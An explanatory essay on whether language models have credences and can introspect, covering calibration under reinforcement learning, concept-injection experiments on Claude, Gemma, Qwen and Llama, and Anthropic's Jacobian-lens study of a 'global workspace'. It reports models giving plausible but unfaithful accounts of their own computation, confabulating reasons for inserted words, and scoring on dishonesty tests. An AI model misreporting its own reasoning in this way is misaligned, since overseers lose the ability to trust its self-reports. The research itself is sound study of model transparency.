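People believe some things more firmly than others, and philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain is 80 per cent confident of rain. The probabilities given to a set of claims are well calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that 80 per cent of the claims given a probability of 0.8 are true.

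Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 78 of them are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 56 are right. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.04. A common measure of calibration averages them, weighted by the number of answers:

calibration error = (100/200) × 0.12 + (100/200) × 0.04 = 0.08

A model can be well calibrated but uninformative. If half the statements on a test are true, a model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero.

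Pretraining encourages calibrated probabilities for tokens. Take a large group of questions that the network can't tell apart, where the text gives the answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time. If the network gives "yes" a probability of p and "no" the rest, its average loss is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.8. Now suppose that reinforcement learning rewards each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0. The average reward is

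0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

This is highest when p is 1, so training pushes the model towards always saying "yes", even though "yes" is wrong a fifth of the time. Preference training can have a similar effect if judges like confident answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were very well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, and how much calibration worsens depends on the reward used and on how strongly a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

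A different reward can encourage calibration. Economists sometimes pay people according to the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − x)² if a claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false, where x is the confidence they reported. Someone with a credence of 0.7 can expect 0.79 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.70 for reporting 1. Herrmann and Levinstein reject such payments for models for the same reason they reject bets, but developers could use the formula as a reward in training. The model might then report well-calibrated numbers without having credences. Stephanie Lin and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

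### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences work, even if models have them.

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is in a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose it answers 75 per cent. Keeling and Street object that software picks this answer at random from several possible ones, so whether the model reports its credence correctly is partly a matter of luck. This is a problem for any single answer, but people's reports also vary from one occasion to the next, and we can average repeated answers. A deeper problem is that models learn from text in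 which people state their confidence, so a model could produce a suitable number without basing it on any credence of its own.

**Repeating the question.** If the model names Fincher in 95 out of 100 attempts, its confidence in that answer may be about 95 per cent. But the frequency depends on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens. With only two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise a probability of 0.75 to 0.90. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and excluding no tokens, which preserves the probabilities the model learned. They say we still lack an account of why an answer's frequency should match the model's confidence in it.

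**Reading the probabilities.** A researcher can skip the sampling and look at the probability of "Yes". The difficulty is that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence concerns a proposition. Suppose it gives 0.55 to "Yes", 0.15 to "yes" and "sure" together, 0.15 to "No", 0.12 to "probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules:

| Rule | Credence in this example |
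|---|---|
| Use "Yes" alone | 0.55 |
| Add the words that mean the same | 0.70 |
| Divide that total by the total for all forms of yes and no | 0.82 |

The first rule leaves out other ways of agreeing, and the second counts irrelevant words as doubt. The third omits "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine a 12 per cent chance of saying "probably" with a 70 per cent chance of saying yes. The figures can also change if the researcher rewords the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

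These objections show that none of the three numbers is identical to the model's credence. They are less damaging if researchers treat the numbers as imperfect measurements of it. A thermometer's reading depends on where we put it, but we can still learn the temperature by using several thermometers and correcting for known errors. The comparison is limited because we have better independent reasons to think there is a temperature than to think the model has a credence.

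Probes also output probabilities, but Levinstein and Herrmann explain why these aren't credences either. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about shares could make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts would depend entirely on that advice, but they wouldn't be the uncle's opinions. Similarly, training makes a probe accurate regardless of what the model does with the information. The method of Burns and colleagues is even less suitable for measuring credences, because its confidence loss pushes every output towards 0 or 1.

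Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a better test for degrees of belief. Researchers could describe an urn with six yellow and four purple balls, and train a probe on statements such as "The ball drawn is purple", labeled 0.4 instead of true or false. If the probe also worked for dice and lotteries, the model would at least contain a graded state that follows the chances. To show that this state works as a credence, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model then recommends different bets.

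## Whether models can report their own internal states

Asking a model what it believes would be much easier than reading its activations, but the model could give a fluent and plausible account of its thinking whatever was happening inside it. It learned to talk about itself from text in which people describe their own minds, and then from descriptions of itself that developers chose for post-training.

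A model can give an incorrect account of how it reached a correct answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the rough size of the total, while others computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. Training rewards right answers and plausible explanations, and neither reward requires the explanation to match the computation.

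To find out whether a model's self-report depends on the state it describes, researchers need to know about that state independently of the report. One way is to create the state in the model themselves.

### The injection test

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a vector for a known concept to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed. For the concept of bread, the calculation is

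v = activation for "Tell me about bread" − average activation for other words

h′ = h + α × v

h is an activation in the residual stream, and α sets the strength of the injection. Claude was told in the prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In one trial, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It gave this answer before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

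At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The released Claude models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests that the successes weren't just false alarms. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the 20 per cent may be out of date.

The vector doesn't seem to make Claude more likely to say yes in general. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no rise in yes answers. Claude also doesn't seem to claim a detection just as an excuse to act on an urge to talk about bread created by the vector. When the prompt invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected injections 18 per cent of the time. Detection depended heavily on Claude knowing what to look for.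 When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave 2 replies out of 50 that suggested introspection.

Another experiment tested whether Claude could distinguish its own words from words inserted into its reply. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into Claude's activations before the inserted word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Claude's answers therefore seem to depend on its earlier activations as well as the text, but its explanations can be invented even when its answers draw on those activations.

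In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models detect vectors injected into their activations. In Gemma 3 27B, some features respond to injected vectors and suppress features that would make the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. Preference training seems to matter most. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points more often when there was none than when there was one. After direct preference optimisation, it made the claim 9.8 points more often when there was an injection than when there was none.

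Post-training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues erased the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests. Gemma then detected 63.8 per cent of injections, up from 10.8 per cent, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. If so, a model's denial that it has internal states is no better evidence than its claim to have them.

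### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The table compares their results with those for Gemma.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction erased | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
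| Qwen3 235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The figures for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent replies, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. But in every row, the model detected far more injections than it could name.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept.

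When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen replied, the model detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, which fits the idea that continued steering gradually pushes the model towards the right word. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

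Even the detection results should be discounted somewhat. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen also claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen answered yes clearly more often to the question about its own state than to the other questions.

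Two other experiments suggest that models can report more than the fact that something has changed. In one, described in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during an earlier turn of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and had the model pick the concept from a shuffled list by number. The answers carried information about the concept, and because they were digits, they can't be explained by the injection making the model more likely to say the concept's name, such as "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them as effects of an injection.

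Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked models which of ten words had an activation that had been altered by injecting a concept. Three small models picked the right word 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the models couldn't infer it from text they had already written. One or two attention heads in each model helped to select the word, and redirecting their attention to another word tended to change the answer. But the researchers chose the concepts because they had worked well beforehand, and the models correctly answered "none" in only 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection.

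An independent researcher tried to repeat Lindsey's result with 400 injections into Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes, with no false alarms in 80 controls. Llama replied coherently after weak injections but didn't mention the concept, and after strong ones it named the concept amid nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald's positive results on the same model make it unlikely that Llama lacks the ability altogether. The failed attempt used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and it counted a trial as a success only if Llama coherently noticed the injection and named the concept at once. Still, an ability that disappears with these experimental choices isn't a reliable way to find out what a model thinks.

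### Thin and demanding accounts of introspection

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan have proposed a thin account, on which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. This suits an engineer who only wants reliable reports, but a printer that displays "ink low" would arguably meet both conditions. A model also meets them if it reads its own rambling output and correctly concludes that its temperature setting is high, because the setting caused the rambling. Yet anyone reading the same text could have drawn the same conclusion.

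Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore defend a more demanding account that requires privileged access, meaning that the model has a better route to its own states than an outsider has. Lindsey's standard is also demanding, with four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true of the internal state.
- **Grounding.** If the state had been different, the report would have been different.
- **Internality.** The state affects the report inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
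- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state, instead of merely putting the state into words.

The last condition rules out a case that would satisfy the thin account. If someone stimulates a model's activations for "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The report is accurate and was caused by the state it describes, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself.

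Successful injection trials meet the first three conditions fairly well, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect. To answer "yes", the model has to judge that something is unusual, and a vector for bread doesn't contain that judgement. Critics reply that a general anomaly detector would be enough to produce the answer, and they want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting a change in one's own processing is already introspection if the other conditions hold. That seems reasonable, but this kind of introspection is narrow. A person who feels odd without knowing why has noticed something about their own mind, but we couldn't learn their beliefs from it.

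### The Jacobian lens

Injected vectors are also artificial. In July 2026 Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied states that Claude forms by itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to look for the parts of an activation that Claude is ready to put into words. Sutradhar and Roger applied the same method to false facts in prompts.

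The method measures what happens to the output if an activation changes very slightly. Let h(t) be the activation at position t in some middle layer, and let f(t′) be the vector after the last layer at the same position or a later one. Then

J = average over prompts, t and t′ of ∂f(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

J is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each entry of the final vector changes for a small change in each entry of h. The function norm rescales the result, and W contains the output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The lens replaces the remaining layers with average slopes and produces a ranked list of tokens.

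The lens averages an activation's effects over a thousand prompts. In a single prompt about legs, an activation for spiders might make Claude more likely to say "eight". Across many unrelated prompts, effects like this mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider". The lens therefore finds words that an activation disposes Claude to say, now or later, even if Claude never says them in the conversation.

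Each token has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether it works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists find in the brain. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to many of them at once, for speech, planning and reasoning.

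### Report, control, reasoning and reuse

To test report, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, Claude said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. Some success was to be expected, because the lens was designed to find directions that affect words. The researchers therefore also took ordinary concept vectors, like those in the injection test, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part worked 59 per cent of the time, even though it accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping the outside part, scaled to the same size, worked 5 per cent of the time.

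**Deliberate control.** When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly and the lens showed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers. The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling Claude to ignore the concept made it appear more often than that, but less often than telling Claude to think about it, as happens with people who try not to think of a white bear.

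**Silent reasoning.** To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal, although neither the prompt nor the answer names it. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number did. This suggests that Claude used the animal to find the number, and that the swap didn't work only because the spider direction already contained some "eight".

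**Flexible reuse.** If a model can use the same internal state for many purposes, replacing that state should affect all of them. The researchers replaced Claude's representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave China's in each case. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either reuse is real but inconsistent, or the lens finds some concepts much better than others.

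### What Claude can do without these states

Much of Claude's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

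In a broader test, the researchers erased the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers, sparing words that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to say. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text about as well as before. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed a silent intermediate step, to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

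### Limits and outside reactions

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its output is also an unstructured list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear, it doesn't show how Claude connects them, which is the binding problem again. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and the lens finds little in the first third of the network, either because there is nothing to find or because the method fails there.

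Anthropic published invited replies from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but point to differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. People can also hold only three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space holds about 25 active words, though many of those words overlap in meaning and later analysis suggested about six distinct ideas.

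Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims: that Claude has a set of especially accessible representations, that these form a unified stream, and that Claude has a full workspace connecting specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The representations might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms and look like one system only because the same lens picks them all out. The third claim also requires specialised modules, and nobody has shown that Claude has them.

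The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on translation and found a weak effect on verbal reports. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is less capable. Swaps also changed Qwen's answers to two-step factual questions, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This test therefore doesn't show that Qwen reasoned through the step. Nanda is still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he considers the lens a useful but imperfect way to read it.

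### Access, experience and belief

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it. All these experiments concern access. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of access would leave nothing else to explain. Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain whether models have experiences, partly because experience may require a living body or some other condition that models don't meet. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

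Claude's descriptions of its own experience are weak evidence about whether it can report its internal states. Suppressing part of the J-space made these descriptions flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, whoever is supposed to have it.

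The results add to the case that models have beliefs, because a belief should be available for many purposes. Swapping France for China often carries over to questions about capitals, languages and continents, whereas when researchers edited a network to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change did not carry over to obvious consequences. There is also evidence that the states behind Claude's reports affect its conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. It then became more honest on uninterrupted tasks, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Erasing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22.

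But the lens finds concepts, and a belief is an attitude to a whole proposition. The lens shows "orange" when Claude is thinking of oranges on request, and sometimes when it is trying to ignore them, so the word's presence doesn't show that Claude accepts anything about oranges. Having beliefs also doesn't require the ability to introspect. Small children believe there is milk in the cup before they can say anything about their beliefs.

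The Spanish passage is harder to interpret. After the swap, Claude has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the passage is in French, since it says so and draws conclusions from it, but it keeps writing in Spanish. A representationalist could say that Claude believes the passage is in French and that a separate, automatic process tracks the Spanish, much as a typist's fingers find keys whose positions the typist can't recall. On that reading, Claude's report would be sincere but a poor guide to what it writes next.
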